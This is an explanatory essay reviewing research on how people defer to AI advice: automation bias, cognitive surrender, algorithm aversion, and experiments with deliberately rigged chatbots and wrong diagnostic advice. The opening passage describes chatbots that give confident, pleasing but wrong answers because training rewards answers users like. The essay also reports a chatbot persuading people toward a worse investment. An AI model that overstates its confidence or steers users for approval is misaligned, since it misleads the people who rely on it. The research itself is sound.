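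Chatbots are at risk of the second pattern, partly because some training methods reward answers people like, and people like full, confident ones. Confident mistakes are also harder to penalize. A company may lose customers or face a lawsuit when its chatbot is wrong, but users often never find out about the error, and the chatbot can answer the next person just as firmly. The company's interests only partly overlap with the user's, since it wants people to be satisfied and come back, which an inaccurate answer can also achieve.

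Deference can still be reasonable. If an AI system gets 95 of 100 questions right and a user gets 60 right, the user should usually defer to the system, even if its tone is no guide to whether an answer is correct. In that case, the reason to defer is the system's overall accuracy, and a polished answer should not make the user more willing to defer. How well do people distinguish accuracy from polish?

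### The confidence that people attribute to machines

People think machines are confident even when the machines give no sign of it. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which people watched another agent make a series of choices, such as which of two grainy images contained a striped pattern. The agent never stated its confidence, so observers had to estimate it on a scale from 0 to 100.

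In the first experiment, 113 observers watched choices they thought were made by another person and a robot. The researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and speed, but observers rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It shrank as observers watched more choices but did not disappear.

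The difference was smaller for general knowledge, which is closer to what people ask chatbots about. When the agents judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, observers rated the algorithm's confidence at 63 and the person's at 59. There was no overall difference when the agents judged which emotion a face showed. Observers seem to have attributed more confidence to machines on tasks where they expected machines to do well.

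Colombatto and Fleming tested this explanation. They showed 57 participants two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then set both algorithms' accuracy to 65% without telling the participants, who still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 59 to 55. Beliefs about accuracy therefore change how confident an agent seems, although the effect in this experiment was small.

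These beliefs may also affect what people do. In another of the experiments, 52 participants made a choice about the images, saw an adviser's choice, and could then change their answer. When the adviser disagreed, participants switched about 30% of the time, and they switched more often for an algorithm than for an equally accurate person.

This behaviour is less irrational than it looks. The researchers described the human adviser as a previous participant and the algorithm as one "built and trained to complete this task". Anyone who knew only this would reasonably expect the algorithm to be better. If the participants made a mistake, it was taking too long to learn that the algorithm wasn't better.

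Combining this habit with the confidence heuristic creates a subtler danger. A user who believes a chatbot is accurate will assume it is confident, and may then take that confidence as a further reason to think it accurate. The assumed confidence is not new evidence, because it came from the user's own belief. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that such a loop could increase trust, but they did not test this.

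Work with a real chatbot also suggests that people respond to perceived competence. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate what share of a news article was written by a person and what share by AI. The task is hard, since even people shown whole texts can barely beat chance at telling which ones AI wrote. After giving a first estimate, the students saw one from either GPT-4 or a fellow student, and they moved further towards GPT-4's estimates than towards their peers'. They also moved further towards linguistic experts' estimates than towards those of fellow students.

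GPT-4's advice was better than the students' advice to one another, so the extra trust was justified in this case. But participants' prior beliefs about their advisers partly determined how much they relied on the advice, and their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice. The same beliefs would have led them to rely on bad advice if GPT-4 had been poor at the task.

### What users can tell from an answer

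Reasonable deference would be easier if users could tell an AI system's better answers from its worse ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 301 people could do this with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and short-answer trivia questions. For each question, the researchers extracted the probability that the language model assigned to its answer being right, which a chatbot's users do not normally see. Participants saw a question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

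Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so participants who expected a model's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, were also much weaker than current ones, and there is less room to overestimate a model that is nearly always right.

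A more serious result is that participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability measured independently of how many answers are right overall. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the information in the internal probabilities about which answers to trust therefore did not reach readers. People who thought they knew more about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

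When Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations, participants also trusted longer ones more, even though the added length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants gave lower estimates when an answer began "I am not sure", so they were willing to use signs of doubt when they had them.

For the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own final answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so they would have been slightly more accurate if they had always followed it. This is the study's strongest support for treating deference as reasonable, because these users couldn't tell good answers from bad and lacked the knowledge to correct the bad ones. But most of them were not experts in the subjects, and a physicist who read the same explanations of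 physics questions would have had better grounds for overriding the model.

### How a novice can choose an expert

Philosophers had studied the same problem before chatbots existed. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two supposed experts who disagree. A novice can't assess the technical claims directly. Goldman considered five other kinds of evidence:

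- how the experts argue with each other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what qualified people think of them, including their credentials
- whether they have interests or biases that could distort their views
- how often they have been right before

A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and might also notice who replies more quickly and smoothly. Goldman warned against relying on speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be polished without knowing more. His warning applies even more to chatbots, which produce smooth replies within seconds on nearly any subject. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, observers thought agents were more confident when they answered faster, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more than ratings of the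 person.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can easily check some claims later that they can't assess when an expert makes them. For example, a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Novices also appear willing to use this kind of evidence. Woo describes a study of stock forecasts in which Önkal and colleagues varied both an adviser's past accuracy and whether the adviser was a financial analyst or a taxi driver. Participants who knew less about stocks relied only on past accuracy.

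Users can test a chatbot by asking about things they already know. A nurse might ask one about wound care and, if it does well, trust it about her pension. This kind of inference has some value with human advisers, because people who are good at one thing are often good at related ones. *Large language models don't behave like people*, an article from MIT, describes work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people make the same kind of inference about language models. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will expect the friend to write good sentences too. But language models' strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, so success on one kind of question can be a poor guide to another, even one that seems easier.

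Someone alone with a chatbot has less access to the other kinds of evidence. Usually no rival expert is present to raise objections, and the user may know little about the company's interests. Published test results come closest to credentials, but a high average score does not show whether the system is reliable about one patient's ankles.

### Whether to replace one's own reasons

A novice who has found a source worth trusting must still decide what to do with their own opinion. An epistemic authority is a source whose word people take as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the matter when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out alone. She adapts the idea from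 Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a legitimate directive replaces the reasons people would otherwise have acted on.

Her account concerns what an authority believes, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots believe anything. But her main argument requires only that the source be more reliable than the user. In the example of the 100 yes-or-no questions, the user who always followed the system got 80 right, and the one who sometimes preferred their own judgment got 70. People who keep consulting their own weaker reasons will sometimes follow them instead of the more reliable source, and will usually be wrong when they do.

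Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside have no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, for example, some participants read a health assistant's claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Zagzebski could reply that such a claim is a good reason to stop treating the assistant as an authority. But readers can see that the claim is outrageous only by using what they already know about cancer, and that knowledge is among the reasons the assistant's answer was supposed to replace.

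Lackey argues that people should treat experts as advisers instead. An adviser offers evidence and explains it, and the listener weighs it with everything else they know. The expert's word is itself evidence, possibly very strong evidence, so a novice with only a vague hunch will end up believing almost exactly what the expert says, as Zagzebski would recommend. Lackey and Zagzebski would give different advice to a novice who has a strong reason to disagree with the expert.

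The arithmetic of weights helps to show when each view gives better results. Replacing one's own reasons corresponds to a weight of 1. The formula for the best weight never reaches 1 unless the adviser is perfect, but it assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that the AI system has already used everything the driver knows about the city, and live traffic data as well. Her error is then the system's error plus some unrelated extra error of her own, and her final error becomes

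final error = adviser's error + (1 − w) × her extra error

If the system has all the user's evidence and uses it well, she should adopt its estimate outright, because giving that estimate any weight below 1 only adds error. If she has evidence that the system lacks, such as that a bridge closed an hour ago, she should keep some weight on her own judgment. Zagzebski's rule therefore works best in the first case, and Lackey's in the second.

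Chatbot users often have such evidence, because a chatbot has only the information about their situation that they or their records supply. Suppose the woman with the swollen ankles has also been waking at night short of breath, and did not mention it because she blamed a cold. The chatbot's answer that such swelling is common and usually harmless may be good advice for most people who take her tablets, but swollen ankles together with breathlessness at night can be a sign of heart failure. If she lets the answer replace her own reasons, she discards the one fact that should make her ring her doctor. She could still consider that fact if she treated the answer as evidence, but she would first have to suspect that the breathlessness matters, which a novice may not do.

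## The view that people stop checking once a machine has answered

Suppose the leaflet in the woman's box of tablets told patients to ring a doctor if their ankles swelled and they were short of breath. She could have read it in a minute, but she never opened it because the chatbot had already answered. Researchers who study automation bias think deference goes wrong here, when having an answer leads people to stop looking. She could have stopped without being desperate for relief or considering how much the chatbot knew.

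If people stop checking once a machine has answered, they will follow wrong answers even when better evidence is easy to consult. This prediction helps to distinguish the view from the idea that deference is reasonable.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

The research began with pilots. By the 1990s, cockpit computers planned fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and psychologists wanted to know what happened when the computers were wrong. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the computer did not flag it. An error of commission is following the computer's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. The woman makes an error of omission if she overlooks her breathlessness because the chatbot did not mention it, and an error of commission if she reads the leaflet's warning but stays at home because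 the chatbot reassured her.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended the wrong action. The flight instruments were always right, and the researchers had told the students so. When the aid failed, students who had it responded correctly far less often than students who had only the instruments. It is hard to call this a reasonable response to apparent competence, because the students had a source in front of them that they knew was better.

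The same researchers found in 2000 that students made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The results were less clear when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no reliable difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

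Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that these errors come from the way people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will attend less to the one a machine seems to be handling well. Each flight without a failure makes checking seem less necessary, so the person checks even less and is likely to miss the failure when it comes. Inattention can also explain some errors of commission, because people sometimes look at a reading that contradicts the machine and fail to take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found such errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions did not reliably prevent them.

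The problem persists with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. But the problem could be different with a chatbot than with a cockpit alarm, because users decide whether to ask the chatbot, and it can give them a finished answer with reasons.

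### An experiment with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, which anyone can check by adding $0.05 and $1.05.

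In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short, confident explanation either way.

Participants who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

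The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused errors, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers on their own. A better measure is the fall in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. Participants consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong. If it had no effect on the rest, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. So for every 100 wrong answers people received, they followed about 80, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases. That is still a large effect for puzzles that people could check with simple arithmetic.

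The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants with access to it rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone. Some increase was justified, since people with access scored five points better across both kinds of puzzle. They averaged about 51% because the chatbot was right about half the time. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it was not reliably lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

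### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave then tried to make the effect larger and smaller. In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured unaided performance.

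The table shows the percentage of puzzles that participants got right. In the second and third experiments, the chatbot columns include only participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
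| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure made people less accurate in every column, partly because late answers counted as wrong. People who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer were no more likely to follow it with the time limit (72.3% of the time) than without it (74.6%). Hurried users whose chatbot was right did much better than unhurried people without a chatbot.

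Pay and feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and followed 92.2% of right ones, up from 87.6%. This supports the view that people stop checking, because it shows that many could have caught the mistakes but had not tried hard enough. But Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered. The feedback may have made people try harder, or it may have taught them that this chatbot was unreliable.

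Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

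### System 3 and cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave explain their results by adding a third system to the two that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents. System 2 can correct it, but usually becomes active only when something seems wrong. System 3 is reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head.

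Shaw and Nave think people can use System 3 in two main ways. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest, as an accountant does with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person barely engages with the question and adopts the AI system's answer without checking it. They argue that a fluent, confident answer makes surrender more likely because it removes the conflict or doubt that would normally trigger System 2. In an interview for Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave added that people who surrender do not realise they have handed over the decision.

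Cognitive surrender is less distinct from automation bias than Shaw and Nave suggest. They say that automation bias concerns particular errors, while cognitive surrender is a broader tendency to depend on AI and stop deliberating. But Mosier and colleagues had already defined automation bias by the lack of vigilance behind the errors. Adopting a chatbot's wrong answer to an easily checked puzzle is a clear example of an error of commission.

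The people in the event-planning study who failed to add the missing step to ChatGPT's plan made an error of omission, like a pilot who misses a fault because no warning light came on.

The newer term is still useful when the AI system is right. A student who copies a correct answer without reading it has surrendered but made no error, so researchers who count only errors would miss her. She may learn less, and she will be unprepared when the system is wrong. The term also suits people who choose to ask a chatbot, whereas the pilots had to work with whatever automation the cockpit had.

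The experiments do not show that participants surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense of the word, because Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from participants' answers. Of the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong, they classed 73.2% as surrender because the participant gave the chatbot's answer. That includes anyone who thought hard, made the tempting mistake and then agreed with a chatbot that had made it too. They classed another 19.7% as offloading because the participant rejected the chatbot's answer and gave the right one, but someone who does that has not offloaded the work. In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer and was still wrong.

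An ordinary two-system account could also explain the results, without a third system, if people treat a chatbot's answer much as they treat a strong hunch and check it only when they notice a reason to. Researchers could test for surrender directly by recording whether people worked through the puzzle, or by asking them afterwards to defend an answer they had taken from the chatbot. Someone who had checked the answer should be able to explain why it was right or discover that it was wrong.

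### Whether it is sensible not to check

Participants in these experiments could fairly say that it was reasonable to trust the chatbot. ChatGPT is usually good at short puzzles, and Shaw confirmed in The Capitol Forum's transcript of a conference call (2026) that participants did not know this version was rigged. Someone who expected the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and who would get only about half the puzzles right alone, had little reason to check. They had even less reason in the first experiment, where right answers earned no bonus.

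Shaw and Nave largely accept this. They write in their paper that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be optimal when the system is statistically better than the user. Nave said on the call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But users have to decide whether to check before they know whether the AI is right.

The decision can be put as a comparison. Checking is worthwhile when

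chance the answer is wrong × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of a certain kind of question wrong, a user who checks catches half of its mistakes, and each mistake costs $20. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $20, or 50 cents a question on average, which is not worth five minutes of most people's time. If each mistake costs $20,000, the same check saves $500 on average. A sensible person would therefore accept a chatbot's film recommendation without checking, but would read the medicine's leaflet before taking its advice to ignore a symptom.

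Evidence for automation bias must show that people don't check even when an error would have serious consequences or checking would take little effort, or that they still don't check after learning that the machine is unreliable. A high rate of following wrong answers is not enough, because people who sensibly skip a check will also follow the occasional wrong answer.

The flight-simulator experiment nearly meets this standard, since the students only had to look at instruments they knew to be right. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers weaker support. Paid participants who received feedback could learn that the chatbot was often wrong, but they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. However, each person had only six puzzles with the chatbot, which answered about three of them wrong, so participants received most of the evidence against it when the experiment was nearly over. A longer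 experiment could show whether people eventually stop following an unreliable chatbot.

Shaw suggested on the call that people who get good results from AI on structured tasks such as coding may form a habit of relying on it, then gradually extend that habit to questions where it is less accurate. Each extension would seem justified by the one before. Shaw and Nave did not test this, since their participants used the chatbot in a single session.

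### Professionals given wrong advice

Doctors have strong reasons to check a machine's answer, because their errors can kill people, and they have the knowledge to do it. If deference were only a sensible response by people who know little and risk little, it should mostly disappear among doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians had the original recommendations, and the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

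Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Half the cases contained no planted error, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest.

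Every physician in the trial had taken the training, so the trial does not show that the training was useless. It also included no physicians working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect good advice that one group missed rather than harm from the bad advice it received. Other research suggests that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

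Studies of medical imaging show how the effect changes with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known study. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

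In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms.

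| Study and measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms rated correctly | Right v wrong AI suggestion | 79.7% v 19.8% | 81.3% v 24.8% | 82.3% v 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct plan for the patient | Right v wrong AI estimate | 77.3% v 45.3% | (no such group) | 90.7% v 89.3% |
| Aneurysm study: scans rated unremarkable | No AI v AI false alarm | 63.3% v 23.3% | 60.0% v 46.7% | 63.3% v 63.3% |

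Experience protected readers in all three studies, although very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still lost nearly 37 points. The other two studies were small, and each percentage in the aneurysm study comes from only 30 ratings. The "most experienced" residents in the breast-imaging study were still in training. In cases of cancer, wrong estimates lowered the less experienced residents' rate of correct plans from 92% to 48%.

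### Failing to check, or being unable to

The protective effect of experience is a problem for the view that people stop checking, because a novice may check an AI suggestion carefully and still not see that it is wrong. Results from the breast-imaging study hint that this happened. On a five-point scale, the less experienced residents gave right estimates a median confidence rating of 4 and wrong estimates a 3, so they seem to have had some suspicion. The more experienced residents gave right estimates a 5 and wrong ones a 1. The less experienced residents may have erred more because they did not know enough to act on their doubts than because they ignored the evidence.

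*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people can check an answer and still be misled. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers did not plant the system's errors.

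The advice raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were telling good advice from bad, and that automation bias would have produced far less resistance.

But the physicians' resistance depended on the citations. When they thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The experiment required them to examine the sources, so they had not stopped checking. They were misled because they checked whether the sources seemed to support the answer, and sources can seem to support a wrong one. In a busy clinic, where nobody makes doctors open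 the citations, they could still fail to check at all.

The measured rate at which professionals abandon a right answer also depends on which cases researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts let wrong AI advice overturn a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates among radiologists, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right or the expert was wrong from the start, where this error could not occur. AI advice corrected 29 wrong judgments, so on this measure it did more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the error more frequent, nor did it make Shaw and Nave's participants follow more wrong answers.

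It is also uncertain how much of the effect is due to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. If people stop checking as easily after a colleague's answer as after a computer's, "automation bias" may be partly a general tendency to accept ready-made answers. AI would make this more common by supplying so many of them.

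Appropriate reliance on AI requires accepting correct advice as well as resisting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, versus 9.0% for the public, but they were no more likely to accept advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

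## The view that people trust AI advice too little

In experiments on automation bias, researchers typically plant wrong answers and count how many people follow them. Psychologists who study advice have more often worried about under-reliance, in which people neglect good advice. If under-reliance is the more common mistake, warning people to be sceptical of AI could make their decisions worse.

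### Why people discount advice

Across the datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people moved an average of 39% of the way towards the advice, less than the 50% that is best when the adviser is as accurate as they are. Psychologists call this habit of favouring one's own opinion egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues suspect that it is even stronger, because they found signs that studies in which people moved only a little towards the advice had gone unpublished.

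The usual explanation is that people can see the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. The man who guessed that his car insurance would cost $100 a month may know that he has never had an accident and that his neighbour pays $95. He sees the AI system's estimate of $160 but not the thousands of real quotes it may have drawn on, so his own guess looks better supported. Consistent with this, people take more advice when they say they know little about the subject or when the decision is hard, since they then have fewer reasons of their own to weigh against it.

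People may also discount advice because they don't know how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this with 89 participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, and answered again. Each participant worked with seven advisers, which were on average as accurate as the participants. Everyone learned the right answer after each trial. In the second of two experiments, participants also saw figures for their own accuracy and the adviser's before each round.

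The extra information hardly changed the average weight of advice, which was 0.36 without it and 0.35 with it. Even when the adviser was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, the average weight stayed below 0.5. So people discount advice even when they know the adviser is better. They may have favoured their own judgment because they had seen the dots themselves but could not see what the advice was based on.

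Zonca and colleagues add that people struggle to apply their general knowledge of an adviser to a particular case. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to accepting that an expert usually knows more, but thinking a little too often that this case is an exception.

The same participants gave too much weight to advisers that merely sounded more confident. So people who trust advice too little on average can still trust some advisers too much.

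### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The idea that people are biased against machines in particular comes mostly from the work of Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their 2015 experiments, participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. According to the summary in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), they were put off by seeing it make mistakes.

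Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), one possible reason is that people want perfect predictions from an algorithm and have little tolerance for its mistakes.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite. Laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly did not show it, and they were less accurate because they discounted the algorithm's advice.

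These results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, while Logg's participants received advice from an algorithm they had not seen fail.

Later reviews haven't settled the question. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from earlier work that both attitudes exist and depend on context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found that people generally prefer human advice when they must decide whether to act on it. This preference fades when they evaluate advice as bystanders, and they are more open to AI when little is at stake. Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) likewise found no aversion among participants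 who only had to evaluate answers to economic questions.

How much people prefer human advice to AI advice also depends on which human experts AI is compared with. In research covered by the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?*, people preferred human experts to AI in both health care and finance, but more strongly in health care. They responded to AI similarly in both fields and said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones. Some apparent aversion to AI may therefore be trust in doctors.

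### Preferring a human but following the machine

In November 2026, City St George's, University of London publicised three investment studies with more than 1,250 participants. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much. The news agency pressetext concluded in *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* ("AI sceptics not protected from its influence") that disliking AI does not reduce its effect on people's decisions.

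Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, described what appear to be the first two of these studies, with 138 and 578 people. Participants played an investment game in which their pay depended on their choices. In each round they decided how much to invest, received advice from either an AI system or a human, and decided again. Participants in the first study slightly preferred humans, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans). The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between AI and human advice.

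Pressetext's conclusion is too sweeping, because people who strongly preferred human advisers did give human advice more weight than AI advice, and people who strongly preferred AI did the reverse. A strong dislike of AI therefore seems to have offered some protection in these two studies, though a mild dislike offered none.

People who would rather talk to a person can still find an AI system's advice useful, which helps explain the gap between preference and behaviour. When asked which adviser they prefer, people compare the two, but once they have received a recommendation, they only have to decide whether it is better than their own first idea. Musso found that what people intended to do with the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference between advisers did.

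Other experiments with real stakes found a wider gap. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their pay to a human fund manager or an algorithm. They found that participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two.

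Surveys about imagined situations suggest that AI has less influence. Verdickt (2024), in *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, reports that 3,600 people said they would follow stock-market advice less if AI was involved. They were predicting their own behaviour, which the ChatGPT experiments suggest people do badly.

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues found in two studies that an AI adviser persuaded people as strongly as a human one did, though people trusted it less and approved of it less. People may judge the content of advice separately from its source, which would explain how the same person can show both aversion to AI advice and appreciation of it.

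Chatbots may persuade better than the numerical advisers in older experiments because they give reasons for their advice, which people otherwise cannot see. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Paid human advisers were significantly less effective. These participants did not trust AI too little, and many would have done better if they had trusted it less.

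### Rejecting the advice but losing confidence

AI advice can also affect people who turn it down. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants gave some money to another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They then saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction.

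Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. The usual measure, weight of advice, is 0 for these people, as if the AI system had not influenced them. Their loss of confidence may have been reasonable, since disagreement from a source that might be more accurate is some evidence of a mistake. The drop may have been smaller among people who moved towards the advice because doing so reduced the disagreement.

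The study can't show that AI in particular caused the drop, because every participant received advice and confidence might have fallen without it. The estimates were also scripted, and a working chatbot that explained its estimates might have had a larger or smaller effect.

For some participants, confidence was a useful guide to when to take advice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

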